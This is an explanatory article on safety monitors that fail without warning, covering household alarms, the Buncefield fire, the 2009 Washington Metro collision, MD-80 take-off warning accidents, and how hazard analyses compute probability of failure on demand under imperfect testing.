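# Safety monitors that fail silently, and how hazard analyses credit them

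## What a safety monitor does and what it means to fail silently

A safety monitor is a device, program or person that watches for a hazardous condition and triggers a protective response. Examples include smoke alarms, gas detectors, lifeguards, the pressure sensors that shut down chemical reactors, and the classifiers that screen an AI system's output for dangerous content. Engineers call a monitor an interlock if it blocks or stops the process, like the switch that keeps a washing machine from spinning with its door open. Hazard analysis is the study of what can go wrong in a system and how often. Analysts who judge a hazard acceptable because a monitor protects against it are crediting the monitor with part of the reduction in risk.

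Most safety monitors have nothing to report for nearly all of their working lives. A monitor can lose its ability to protect without any alarm, error message or visible change, and the hazard analysis will still credit it with that protection. Standards call this a dangerous undetected, unrevealed or latent failure, and a plainer name is "silent failure". A household carbon monoxide alarm shows how it happens.

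### Four steps between the gas and safety

A faulty boiler that burns fuel with too little air produces carbon monoxide, which has no colour or smell, so the people living with it depend on an alarm to detect the gas. *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), describes industrial protection systems as sensors, programmable controllers and actuated devices that act to restore a safe state. A household alarm has the same parts, except that a person usually takes the place of the actuated device. The monitor receives a signal, determines whether it indicates the hazard, and sends an alert or a trip (a command that shuts equipment down). Someone or something must then respond effectively while there is still time.

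To receive the signal, the sensor has to come into contact with the gas and react to it. Gas may never reach an alarm in the wrong room. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Failures and Failure Classification*, give the example of a plant gas detector whose cover was left on after commissioning. Gas cannot get in, even if the electronics work. *Leak / gas detection*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, mentions leaks that a detector cannot pick up because of the sensor's position or the weather.

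IChemE's *HSE Issues Safety Alert on Gas Sampling* (2020) describes a fatal explosion that followed a gas detector's failure to detect a flammable vapour. Hot work (welding, cutting or anything else that can ignite a gas) went ahead in the belief that there was no vapour. HSMsearch's *Gas detection safety alert from HSE* (2020) reported that the vapour had stuck to the inner wall of the sampling tube, so none of it reached the detector before the test ended. The title of the regulator's own notice, HSE's *Failure to detect dangerous gas/vapour due to incorrect specification of sample tube*, attributes the failure to the choice of tube. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the detector itself was broken.

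A carbon monoxide alarm's decision to sound depends on both the concentration of the gas and how long it persists. UMEM Educational Pearls, a series of teaching notes from the University of Maryland, gives the usual thresholds: the alarm sounds within 60 to 240 minutes at 70 parts per million, within 10 to 50 minutes at 150, and within 4 to 15 minutes at 400. An alarm that is still quiet after half an hour at 70 parts per million is therefore working as designed. But if the sensor has drifted and registers 150 parts per million as 70, the alarm may stay quiet for up to four hours in air that should have set it off within 50 minutes.

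Sending the alert can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a flat battery, a broken sounder or, in a plant, a cut cable between the detector and the shutdown valve. The response can fail too. Lundteigen and Rausand define a failure against a performance requirement. In their example, a shutdown valve must close within 15 seconds, so one that takes 20 has failed even though it closes. Household alarms leave the response to the occupants and whoever they call. *Indoor Carbon Monoxide*, a study of alarm incidents in council homes in the London borough of Hackney, counted 106 incidents between November 2011 and April 2012. In over a third of them, inspectors identified an issue with at least one gas appliance. The inspectors' response, which included disconnecting appliances and teaching people safer ways to cook, provided the protection.

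Smoke alarms work through the same four steps, and England's fire services record how they perform in real fires. MHCLG's *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026), the housing ministry's official statistics, covers 26,180 dwelling fires in the year to March 2026. A smoke alarm worked as intended in 48% of them. In 23% the home had no alarm. In 19% an alarm was present but did not operate, and in 10% it operated but did not raise the alarm, for example because nobody was in earshot or the occupants did not respond. Among the alarms that did not operate, the smoke never reached the detector in 49% of cases and the fire was in an area without coverage in another 17%, so about two thirds of these failures occurred at the receiving step. Missing or defective batteries accounted for about 5%.

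These figures do not cleanly measure how often smoke alarms fail. Smoke may not reach a detector because the detector is on the wrong floor, or because somebody put out a burning pan before the smoke spread. Fires that a household dealt with alone, thanks to an early alarm, may also be missing from the statistics. Some alarms did not operate because of defects that someone could have found before the fire: battery problems, faulty or badly installed systems, and other acts that stopped the alarm from working. These defects account for about 10% of the non-operating alarms, but about 42% of the casualties in fires where the alarm did not operate.

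### False trips and missed hazards

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes safe failures from dangerous ones. A safe failure makes the protective function operate when it isn't needed, or makes this more likely. A dangerous failure prevents the function from operating when the hazard occurs, or makes it less likely to operate correctly. A partial loss of function can therefore be a dangerous failure. For example, a leak sensor that has lost half its sensitivity has failed dangerously if it is now more likely to miss a leak.

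"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. Lundteigen and Rausand say that a safe failure can cause a loss of production or service but not of safety. That is true of the protective function itself, but a false carbon monoxide alarm still sends a fire crew out on the road, and people who have sat through several may take the battery out. In a plant, an operator tired of spurious trips may put the detector in bypass, so that its signal no longer stops anything. Lundteigen and Rausand list "detector in bypass mode" among operational failures. A nuisance with no direct effect on safety can therefore lead to a complete loss of protection, perhaps known only to the person who switched the bypass on.

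Whether a failure is dangerous depends on the device's job. For a shutdown valve that has to cut off gas, failing to close is dangerous and failing to open is safe. The reverse is true for a valve that has to let water into a sprinkler system.

Engineers also ask whether anybody would know. Lundteigen and Rausand prefer the wording of ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on reliability in the oil and gas industry, in which a detected failure is immediately evident to operating and maintenance staff as soon as it occurs, typically through a diagnostic fault or an alarm. An undetected failure is not immediately evident, and may stay hidden until the component has to do its work. "Revealed" and "unrevealed" express the same distinction. Combining it with the direction of the failure gives four classes, here with a gas detector as the example:

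| | Revealed | Unrevealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | The detector reports a minor fault that does not impair its protection | The detector trips the plant although there is no gas |
| **Dangerous** | The detector reports that its sensor has died, and staff know that they have no protection until they repair it | The sensor has died, the display looks normal, and nobody knows |

Lundteigen and Rausand classify spurious activation (the top right cell) as safe and undetected, even though a plant shutdown is hard to miss. The label makes sense if it refers to the underlying fault, which no diagnostic had reported before the detector tripped.

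The bottom right cell is the silent failure. The bottom left is an equally complete loss of protection, but staff can respond by stopping the process, posting a person with a portable detector, or at least hurrying the repair. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish a failure, which happens at a moment, from a fault, which is the state that follows and lasts for some time. The fault can end as soon as someone repairs it if the dangerous failure is revealed, but if nobody knows of the failure, the fault lasts until a test or a real hazard exposes it. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* concludes that the chance of a monitor not working when needed rises over time, until someone finds and repairs the failure.

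### Why a quiet monitor is ambiguous

A demand occurs when the hazardous condition arises and the monitor has to act. Engineers sort protective functions by how often this happens. In Lundteigen's account, low-demand functions average less than one demand a year, high-demand functions average one or more, and continuous functions run as part of normal operation. Low-demand monitors, such as a gas alarm in a well-kept house, are normally silent.

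Suppose demands come at random, about once in ten years. In roughly nine years out of ten there is no gas to detect, and a working alarm and a dead one both produce a year with no alarms and no accident, so a quiet year is no evidence of whether the alarm works. People still tend to take it as good news, and after several such years they may trust the alarm more than when they bought it, even though its sensor has aged.

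Ryan and Arnold (2011), in *Residential Carbon Monoxide Detector Failure Rates in the United States*, tested 30 detectors in use in homes by exposing them to the gas. More than half did not function properly, alarming too early or too late, and 40% failed to alarm at hazardous concentrations "despite outward indications that they were operating as intended". With so small a sample, the true share that fails to alarm could lie anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 60%, even if the 30 were a random draw from the country's detectors. The devices on sale may also have changed in the fifteen years since. The tests still show that a detector can appear to be working when it cannot detect the gas.

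Pressing the test button would not necessarily have exposed them. On many models the button checks only that power reaches the device or that the sounder works, not that the sensor does. In terms of the four steps, it tests whether the detector can send an alert but not whether it can receive the signal. Age is a better clue to failure than the beep. UMEM Educational Pearls puts the useful life of a detector at up to seven years and notes that those ten years and older had the highest failure rates.

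In the hot-work accident, people had tested for vapour with the instrument shortly before they relied on its reading. They still could not tell whether there was no vapour or the instrument had failed to detect it, because the reading was the same in both cases.

### Credit in one line of arithmetic

Hazard analysts express what a monitor is worth as a multiplication. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the monitor does not do its job when a demand arrives. Multiplying it by the frequency of demands gives the frequency with which the hazard gets through. If a hazard would occur once in 10 years without protection, and the monitor in front of it fails on 1 demand in 100, then:

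0.1 demands per year × 0.01 failures per demand = 0.001 hazardous events per year

The monitor has cut the frequency by a factor of 100, to one event in 1,000 years. The monitor's credit is this factor, which Lundteigen calls the risk reduction factor. In Lundteigen's example, one demand a year and a PFD of 0.005 give one hazardous event in 200 years.

All of this depends on the 1 in 100 being correct. If the sensor failed last spring, the PFD is now 1, and the hazard gets through every time it arises, which is once in 10 years. The hazard record (the maintained table that links each hazard to its causes, controls and remaining risk) will still list it as once in 1,000 years. Operating experience can take years to reveal the error, because if demands arrive at random, once in 10 years on average, a plant with a dead monitor has a better than one in three chance of going ten years without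 a demand, and so without the accident.

The figure also has to cover the whole chain. If each of the four steps works 99 times in 100, independently of the others, all four work together about 96 times in 100, and the monitor fails on roughly 1 demand in 25. A monitor whose sensor has a PFD of 1 in 100 will have a higher PFD than that if nobody can hear its alarm.

The quoted numbers are probably too optimistic. According to slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, manufacturers' failure rates mainly reflect random hardware failures during a device's useful life, and users often experience higher rates. A cover left on a detector is an installation fault, and the same slides note that failure databases often exclude such faults because staff typically correct the ones they detect in the first months of operation. Lundteigen also warns that PFD does not account for every type of failure and depends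 on uncertain assumptions about how well tests and diagnostics work. Analysts start from this multiplication both when they calculate the effect of undetected failures and when they decide what to require before granting credit.

### "Fail-silent" means something else

Computer scientists use a similar term, fail-silent, for a property that designers often want. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a silent failure as one in which a system delivers no service at all, for example when a computer in a network stops sending messages. They call a system fail-silent if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only in this way. A component may instead fail by sending erratic output, which they call babbling. Other computers can work around a silent component more easily than one that sends them wrong values.

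The taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues separately classifies failures as signalled or unsignalled, depending on whether anybody learns of them. An unsignalled failure is close to what safety engineers call an unrevealed failure. Avižienis and colleagues add that the mechanisms that detect failures can themselves fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by missing a loss of function.

The value of fail-silence in a safety monitor depends on how the equipment receiving its messages responds to silence. Suppose a gas detector sends a routine message every second and stops sending when it breaks. If engineers have set the control panel to raise a fault whenever a message is missing, the panel reveals the breakdown within seconds. If the panel reacts only to gas alarms, the same breakdown is a dangerous unrevealed failure.

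A detector that sticks at zero is harder to catch because its messages keep arriving on time and a working detector also sends a steady zero in clean air. HSE's guidance on gas detection calls this an "undetected unsafe state (reading zero)".

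## How industrial and transport monitors have failed without warning

A detector that sticks at zero usually has a part that has worn out, corroded or jammed. Other monitors fail although every part works, because people designed, installed or maintained them wrongly. Engineers call the first kind random hardware failures and the second kind systematic failures. Analysts can estimate how often parts break down by observing many similar devices. A design error, by contrast, is in every copy from the first day, as with the software of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in the 1980s. A maintenance error can disable a monitor minutes after it has passed a test.

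Monitors can stop protecting without anyone noticing in five main ways. First, a sensor can stick or misread. Second, a monitor can lose electrical power, so that it gives no warning at all, and the loss goes unnoticed unless something else reports it. Both are usually breakdowns, although people can also cause them.

People also switch monitors off for testing or repair and forget to switch them back on. In June 2007 an MD-83 airliner took off from Lanzarote without extending its flaps and slats, the wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed. The aircraft had a take-off configuration warning, a horn and recorded voice that sound if the pilots open the throttles before setting the wings. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*, a history of such accidents by the American aviation regulator, explains that the warning works only on the ground, and that it did not sound because an open circuit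 breaker had put some of the aircraft's systems into flight mode. Maintenance staff should have reset the breaker, and the crew should have checked it. According to CIAIAC, Spain's air accident investigation commission, the crew had trouble finding the breaker when they looked for it, because maintenance staff had used it so often that the white band marking an open breaker had turned greyish. The aircraft rolled to 63 degrees one way and 60 degrees the other before it gained enough speed to fly steadily, and it landed safely.

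A monitor's threshold or installation may also be unsuitable for its operating conditions, as with the gas detector whose cover was left on. In December 1968 a Pan American Boeing 707 tried to take off from Elmendorf Air Force Base in Alaska with its flaps retracted, and the warning did not sound. The crash killed the crew of three. The FAA summary attributes the missing warning to the system's inadequacy in cold weather, and also criticises how service bulletins, the manufacturer's notices about modifications, were controlled.

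Finally, people can fail to act on an alarm that works. When LAPA 3142 began its take-off run in Buenos Aires in 1999, a warning sounded correctly because the aircraft was not ready. The crew carried on without realising that the flaps were retracted, and 67 people died. Staff can also disregard signs that the monitor itself is faulty, as they did before the Buncefield fire and the Washington Metro collision.

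### Buncefield, 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. Two monitors should have prevented an overflow. A gauge displayed the petrol level in the control room and was meant to trigger alarms at three successively higher levels. If the petrol rose past all three, an independent high-level switch should have sounded a final alarm and automatically closed the valves on the incoming pipelines.

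The official investigation, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, found that the gauge on Tank 912 stuck at 03:05. The display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling, and none of the three alarms could sound because they all used the stuck reading. The supervisors normally relied on the alarms, so nothing prompted them to intervene. They had one screen for all the tanks, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. The high-level switch did not operate either, and at 05:37 petrol began to spill from the vents in the tank roof.

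The switch had not broken. In normal use, the tank's floating lid would rise until it lifted a weight, which moved a magnet and set off the alarm circuit. Technicians could test the circuit without the lid by raising a check lever, which had to be horizontal for the switch to work. But TAV Engineering, the manufacturer, had designed the switch so that it could also detect low levels, which technicians tested by lowering the lever. On a high-level switch, lowering the lever disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but staff at Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, apparently thought the padlock was only there to deter tampering and did not fit it.

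A technician could leave the lever down after a test, or it could fall by itself. The switch could therefore pass a test, because raising the lever sounded the alarm, and be useless a few minutes later.

The gauge had been stuck for two and a half hours when the tank overflowed. It had stuck 14 times since 31 August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance. The switch could have been disabled since its installation on 1 July 2004, more than 17 months before the fire, or since the last test that left the lever unsecured.

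Anyone who understood the lever could have found the fault by looking at it. The gauge's fault was also detectable, because a tank receiving petrol should not show a constant level. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the system at Buncefield already had a function that compared a tank's intended and actual movements, but apparently nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912 that weekend.

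Staff knew the gauge was unreliable. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in Motherwell, but nobody properly identified the cause. Staff did not enter the 14 failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. One supervisor asked for a second high-level switch because he no longer trusted the gauging system. An IChemE commentary adds that maintenance tests showed that the high-level switch worked, while operating staff said it did not.

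The site relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. It had also become used to running without the switch. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 did not work, yet they kept using the tank for about three months before the switch was replaced. A busy neighbouring tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months. The emergency stop button on the control room screen had never been connected to anything, and several supervisors did not know this.

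More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. Someone pressed the fire alarm button at 06:01, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, perhaps because it happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. The fire lasted five days.

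The gauge broke down repeatedly, and poor maintenance allowed this to continue. The switch had a design fault that the manufacturer did not explain and the installer did not understand. The lever's lower position had no use on Tank 912. After the fire, TAV added a pin that prevents the lever from dropping below horizontal.

### Washington Metro, 2009

The Washington Metro detects trains by dividing its track into sections, each with its own track circuit. A transmitter at one end of each section sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrives, it energises a relay, which indicates that the section is empty. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the relay de-energises and indicates that the section is occupied. The control system should then slow or stop any train behind. Engineers regard this arrangement as fail-safe because a broken wire or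 a dead transmitter also interrupts the signal and makes an empty section look occupied.

On 22 June 2009 a section of track near Fort Totten station registered as empty while a train was standing on it. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traced this to stray pulses from the transmitter's own electronics. The pulses reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack rather than the rails, and they resembled the genuine signal closely enough to energise the relay.

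The circuit had failed to detect almost every train for five days. The failures began early on 17 June, after a crew replaced one of the devices that connect the circuit to the rails and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make the circuit work. The crew had happened on a setting at which the pulses hid trains. In tests after the accident, the pulses did not hide a train at 30% or 60%.

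For five days the fault caused no collision, because a train that entered the section also stopped receiving speed commands. It slowed and coasted into the next section, where the control system detected it again, and then continued. There is no record that any train operator reported this. On 22 June, train 214 was travelling slowly because of congestion ahead and stopped entirely within the faulty section, which was 738 feet long. Train 112, running automatically behind it, had received a command to stop. After 39 seconds it received a command to resume at 55 miles an hour, and it struck train 214 less than a minute later. In hazard analysis terms, the monitor had been failing continuously, but the first real demand on it came only when a train stopped within the faulty section with another behind it.

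There had been several chances to find the fault. Since December 2007, the circuit had been intermittently "bobbing", flickering between occupied and empty with no train present. A false "occupied" is a failure in the safe direction, and staff were used to it. The crew on 17 June saw the circuit bobbing, reported it, watched two trains pass and went off duty. The crew leader recalled that the circuit had detected the first train, but the recorded data show that it had not. The maintenance centre opened a work order at 06:50 that day, and nobody had acted on it by the time of the collision. Managers reviewed lists of incident tickets, and this work order had no ticket attached.

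Technicians also ran a routine test on the same day, and the circuit passed. Ten feet from the transmitter end, they placed a metal connection called a shunt across the rails to imitate a train's wheels. Investigators later found that the circuit could detect a shunt there but not in the middle of the section. A 2006 engineering bulletin had called for shunts at both ends and in the middle when crews fitted this make of replacement part. The crew leader said her crew had done this and the circuit had detected all three, but the data were too erratic to confirm her account. HSE warns in its guidance on proof testing that a test method may be unable to reveal every kind of failure, and a single shunt near the transmitter could not reveal the failure in the middle of the section.

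The control centre's software did raise an alarm whenever the circuit gave a false indication. The Metro had classified these alarms as minor, so they appeared briefly before the software acknowledged and deleted them. A symbol for a misreporting circuit stayed on the screen as long as the computer could detect the discrepancy. Controllers saw a lot of false information, because the same software created and deleted over 1,000 "ghost trains" a week.

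The Metro had also received a serious warning four years earlier. In June 2005 a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains in succession. The operators of the trains behind saw them and braked, stopping by their own estimates about 50 and 20 feet short. Engineers could not establish the cause, but they replaced all the components, wrote an improved test procedure and built software to search the stored data for similar failures. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the 2009 collision knew the improved procedure, which would have exposed the fault at Fort Totten. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been failing to detect trains since at least 1988, the earliest year on record.

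The collision killed nine people, including the operator of train 112, and emergency services took 52 to hospital. Investigators found her emergency brake button pressed.

This case is hard to classify as either a breakdown or a systematic failure. The relays and the newly installed part met their specifications. The NTSB blamed both a failure of the electronic modules and the manufacturer's lack of a maintenance plan to detect stray signals as the modules aged. A repair then brought out the weakness. When the Metro tested 1,482 circuits later that year, it found similar stray pulses reaching the receiver in 82 of them. In eight of those, the pulses were strong enough to need correction.

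### Northwest 255 and Spanair 5022

The same type of take-off warning that was switched off at Lanzarote in 2007 failed in two far worse accidents involving MD-82 airliners, a model closely related to the Lanzarote aircraft.

On 16 August 1987 the crew of Northwest 255 began their take-off from Detroit with the flaps and slats retracted. They had entered the correct flap setting in a mechanical computer but had not moved the flap lever. The take-off warning should have sounded once either throttle passed a third of its travel, because the lever position did not match the setting in the computer.

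NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988) reports that one of the warning unit's power supplies was receiving no electricity. Investigators inferred this partly from the cockpit recording. The aircraft had two voice alarms for a stall (the loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle), which produced a slight echo when they sounded together, but the recording contained only one voice. The missing stall alarm shared a power supply with the take-off warning, which had also been silent. By elimination, the investigators traced the loss of power to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat.

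Investigators could not determine why the breaker passed no current. Somebody might have pulled it to stop a nuisance alarm, which would be a bypass. The other possibilities were breakdowns. The breaker might have tripped without the crew noticing, or it might have looked closed while dirt or a film on its contacts blocked the current. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) relayed a newspaper report that the manufacturer had warned airlines years earlier about unreliable breakers of this type. The manufacturer later favoured the bypass explanation. According to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), it asked for the investigation to be reopened because the same pilots might have disconnected a similar alarm on another aircraft two days before the crash. The manufacturer had an obvious interest in that explanation, and a disconnection two days earlier would not prove that the pilots disconnected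 the alarm at Detroit.

Whatever the cause, the warning system lost power either during the aircraft's previous stop, at Saginaw, or afterwards. An off-duty first officer riding in the cockpit had heard its "flaps, flaps" warning after the aircraft landed there. The aircraft left Saginaw at about 18:53 and crashed at about 20:46.

The warning unit had a fail light, but it lit only for internal faults. The manufacturer designed it this way so that mechanics could respond to the light by replacing the unit. Yet the failure analysis that the regulator approved when it certified the aircraft credited the light with also reporting a loss of input power. The Detroit Free Press reported testimony that this part of the analysis was "clearly in error", and that the light in pilots' training simulators did come on when power was lost. Pilots trained on them could reasonably have taken an unlit light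 to mean that the warning unit had power.

The crew had two other ways to discover the loss. One was the circuit breaker inspection on the checklist, but the first officer completed it within two seconds, and the breaker could have opened afterwards. The other was to test the warning itself. According to AOPA's *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, Northwest required this test when a crew first received an aircraft. This crew received theirs in Minneapolis, three flights before the fatal one, and Northwest did not require another test at Detroit.

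The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. According to the FAA account, the probable cause was the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, and the warning's lack of power was a contributing factor.

Afterwards the NTSB recommended that the fail light come on when the warning system lost power. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA Seeks Takeoff Alarm Lights for Commercial Jets* described a proposal to require such a light on more than 3,700 aircraft. But for the MD-80 family, the regulator adopted a different remedy in 1990. Pilots often taxied on one engine, and pushing its throttle forward could set off the warning, which gave them a reason to pull the breaker. The new design required both throttles to move before the warning sounded. The NTSB accepted this change, which removed a motive for disabling the warning but did not make a breaker that failed by itself any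 easier to notice. A test before each take-off would help crews notice such a failure, and AOPA says that the regulator required one after the accident.

Twenty-one years later, on 20 August 2008, Spanair 5022 took off from Madrid with its flaps and slats retracted, and the warning again failed to sound. The Spanish investigators could not reliably establish why. One possible clue was that the crew had abandoned an earlier take-off because the outside-air temperature probe gave an excessively high reading, according to Lacagnina's (2012) summary of the investigators' final report. La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people* reported that the reading had reached 104°C, which indicated that the probe's heater was running on the ground, although it was designed to run only in flight.

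A provisional report suggested that a single faulty relay, R2-5, could explain both the hot probe and the silent warning. Like the open breaker at Lanzarote 14 months earlier, it could have made equipment behave as though the aircraft were in the air when it was still on the ground. If so, the warning had probably been disabled since before the first takeoff attempt, over an hour earlier. The probe was disconnected and the aircraft taxied out again. Testing the warning horn then would probably have exposed the failure, unless the relay was faulty only intermittently.

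Of the 172 people on board, 154 died. As with Northwest 255, the initial failure may have been a component breakdown, but nobody can be certain. In the Northwest case, nothing indicated that the warning was dead because the light was designed with no way to show a loss of power.

The FAA account also includes Delta 1141, which crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth in August 1988, a year after Northwest 255, killing 14 people. The crew had not set the flaps properly, and the take-off warning failed to alert them. An analyst could not work out how often the warning fails even from a complete list of accidents, because the list would contain only flights on which the crew forgot the flaps and the warning was also dead. It would leave out most flights on which the warning sounded and the pilots stopped, since these usually don't end in an accident.

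## The arithmetic of undetected failure

Accident lists cannot show how often a take-off warning fails, and most plants have too few real demands on a gas detector to measure how often it fails. Engineers therefore calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD) from two numbers that are easier to find: how often devices of the same type fail dangerously without anyone noticing, and how long such a failure can stay hidden before a test exposes it.

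### One monitor with perfect tests

Suppose staff fully test a single monitor every τ hours. This is a proof test, a periodic test meant to find failures that nothing else has revealed, and τ is the proof-test interval. The monitor works just after each test, but from then on it can fail silently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it has failed t hours after the test is therefore 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small.

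The chance of a dead monitor thus climbs in a nearly straight line, from zero after one test to λτ just before the next, when staff find and repair any failure. A demand can arrive at any moment in between, so analysts use the average height of the line, which is half its peak:

PFD ≈ λτ/2

Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, derives this result and points out that the PFD is also the fraction of time the monitor is in a failed state. Failures occur at rate λ, and each lasts half a test interval on average before a test detects it.

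Take a monitor with λ = 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or one silent failure in about 57 years of service, and test it once a year (8,760 hours):

2×10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

The monitor fails on about 1 demand in 114, so it reduces the risk by a factor of about 114. It is dead for an average of 77 hours a year, but a typical owner would see more than 50 years with no failure and then one in which the monitor is dead for months.

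Testing every two years instead doubles the PFD to 0.0175, and testing monthly cuts it to 0.0007. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, stress that changing the interval changes the PFD without anyone replacing equipment. The PFD is also an average, and the chance that this monitor has failed rises to 0.0175 just before a yearly test. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, warn that a monitor's PFD can meet its target on average but exceed it towards the end of each interval.

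λ has to cover everything between the hazard and the response. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, use hypothetical but realistic rates of 1×10⁻⁶ per hour for a pressure sensor, 1×10⁻⁷ for the controller and 3×10⁻⁶ for the valve. The PFDs of the parts add up as long as each is small, which gives about 0.018 for the whole chain with yearly tests. The valve accounts for nearly three quarters of that, so buying a better sensor would achieve little.

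### What diagnostics remove

The λ in the formula includes only the failures that diagnostics miss. A diagnostic is an automatic check that runs while the monitor is in service, such as one that raises a fault when a sensor's signal disappears or leaves its normal range. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these checks find.

Lundteigen works through the example of a sensor with four dangerous failures per million hours. Diagnostics reveal three of them, so the coverage is 75%. Staff test the sensor yearly and take eight hours to repair it. The hidden failures contribute 0.0044 to the PFD and the revealed ones only 0.000024. Revealed failures are three times as common, but each disables the sensor for eight hours, whereas a hidden one disables it for about 4,380. Without the diagnostics, all four would be hidden and the PFD would be 0.0175.

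This is why analysts usually leave revealed failures out of the calculation, but they can do so only if repairs are quick. Lundteigen gives the example of seabed equipment, which may take weeks or months to retrieve and replace. If the sensor above took three months to repair and the process kept running without it, revealed failures would contribute 0.0066, more than the hidden ones.

An operator or an automatic system also has to act on the diagnostic's report. Hauge and colleagues ask whether a detected fault shuts the process down automatically or only raises an alarm that an operator must answer. They also count failures that staff happen to notice between tests, such as a frozen reading or a detector still in bypass, though staff have few chances to notice these on an unmanned platform.

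An analyst who credits a diagnostic with detecting a failure it cannot detect will enter hours of lost protection when the true figure may be months. The failure analysis for the MD-80's take-off warning contains this error in its treatment of the fail light.

### Tests that miss some failures

A proof test rarely finds every hidden failure. The reasons Green and Bell list include testing outside normal operating conditions, not checking for blockages in the small pipes that connect an instrument to the process, and not confirming that a valve closes fully. Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck (2016), in *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests*, call the assumption that tests reveal all such failures "overly optimistic" for many applications. A complete test may require staff to deliberately upset the process, which is often impractical and sometimes dangerous.

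Proof-test coverage, C, is the share of otherwise undetected dangerous failures that the test finds. It is easily confused with diagnostic coverage, which applies to a monitor's self-checks. A monitor can have excellent self-checks and a poor yearly test, or the reverse. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, gives typical proof-test coverages of 85 to 95% for pressure transmitters and 50 to 95% for valves, depending largely on how staff test them.

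Failures that the test finds stay hidden for τ/2 on average, as before. The others stay until somebody overhauls or replaces the monitor at the end of its service life, T, and so last T/2 on average:

PFD ≈ Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2

Suppose the yearly test of the monitor above finds 70% of failures, and its owner replaces it after 15 years (131,400 hours). The first term is 0.006 and the second is 0.039, which total about 0.046. The risk reduction is 22 instead of 114, although the device and test dates are the same. The second term is larger, even though it covers only 30% of the failures, because those failures last 15 times as long.

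The table shows what the owner could do about it.

| Test and replacement | PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly test finding 100% | 0.0088 | 114 |
| Yearly test finding 70%, replacement after 15 years | 0.046 | 22 |
| Same test every month | 0.040 | 25 |
| Yearly test finding 90%, replacement after 15 years | 0.021 | 48 |
| Yearly test finding 70%, replacement after 5 years | 0.019 | 52 |

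Twelve times as much testing gains almost nothing. A more thorough test or an earlier replacement more than doubles the credit.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* makes the same point with a shutdown valve in a plant that stops once every four years. With a full test at each stop, the valve's PFD is 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months would reveal two of its failure modes, a sticking valve and a solenoid that does not vent, and would lower the PFD to 0.015. But this partial test cannot show whether the valve closes completely, so even if staff ran it every hour, the PFD would not fall below 0.014.

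The damage from a poor test also takes time to appear. Green and Bell compare coverages from 50% to 100% for a component with a yearly test. In the first year the PFD is the same for all of them, because the first test has not yet taken place. After ten years, the component whose test finds only half the failures has an average PFD 5.5 times as high as the one with a perfect test. In the example above, the average is 0.046, but the chance that the monitor is dead during its last year is about 1 in 12.

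C is often little more than a judgement. Gabriel and colleagues report that few manufacturers supply figures for it, especially for valves. They say a device is usually thoroughly overhauled or replaced after 15 to 20 years, but in the worst case it stays in place for the life of the plant, which can be 30 or 40 years. Over 30 years, the formula gives our monitor a PFD of about 0.085 and a risk reduction of only 12.

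### Failures that testing more often cannot reduce

Norwegian oil companies, suppliers and researchers developed a method called PDS, a Norwegian acronym for the reliability of computer-based safety systems. It has a separate term for test-independent failures, which neither diagnostics nor the proof test can reveal but a real demand would. In the handbook by Hauge and colleagues, the probability that an average demand meets no protection is:

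critical safety unavailability = PFD + P(TIF)

P(TIF) is the probability that the monitor fails because of such a hidden fault. One of the handbook's examples is a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas into its housing through a special port. If dirt has blocked the main openings, the detector passes the test but cannot detect a leak. Another is a valve that closes in every test but has an actuator too weak to close it against the pressure of a real emergency.

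If P(TIF) for our monitor is 0.005, an invented figure, the total is 0.0138 with perfect yearly tests of everything else and 0.0057 with monthly tests. Even continuous testing would leave 0.005, so the monitor could never reduce the risk by more than a factor of 200. The interval τ does not appear in P(TIF) because repeating a test does not change what it can detect. At Fort Totten, testing every morning with a shunt ten feet from the transmitter would still have missed the fault. To reduce P(TIF), engineers have to change the test, for example by releasing gas outside the detector's housing, or remove the fault from the design.

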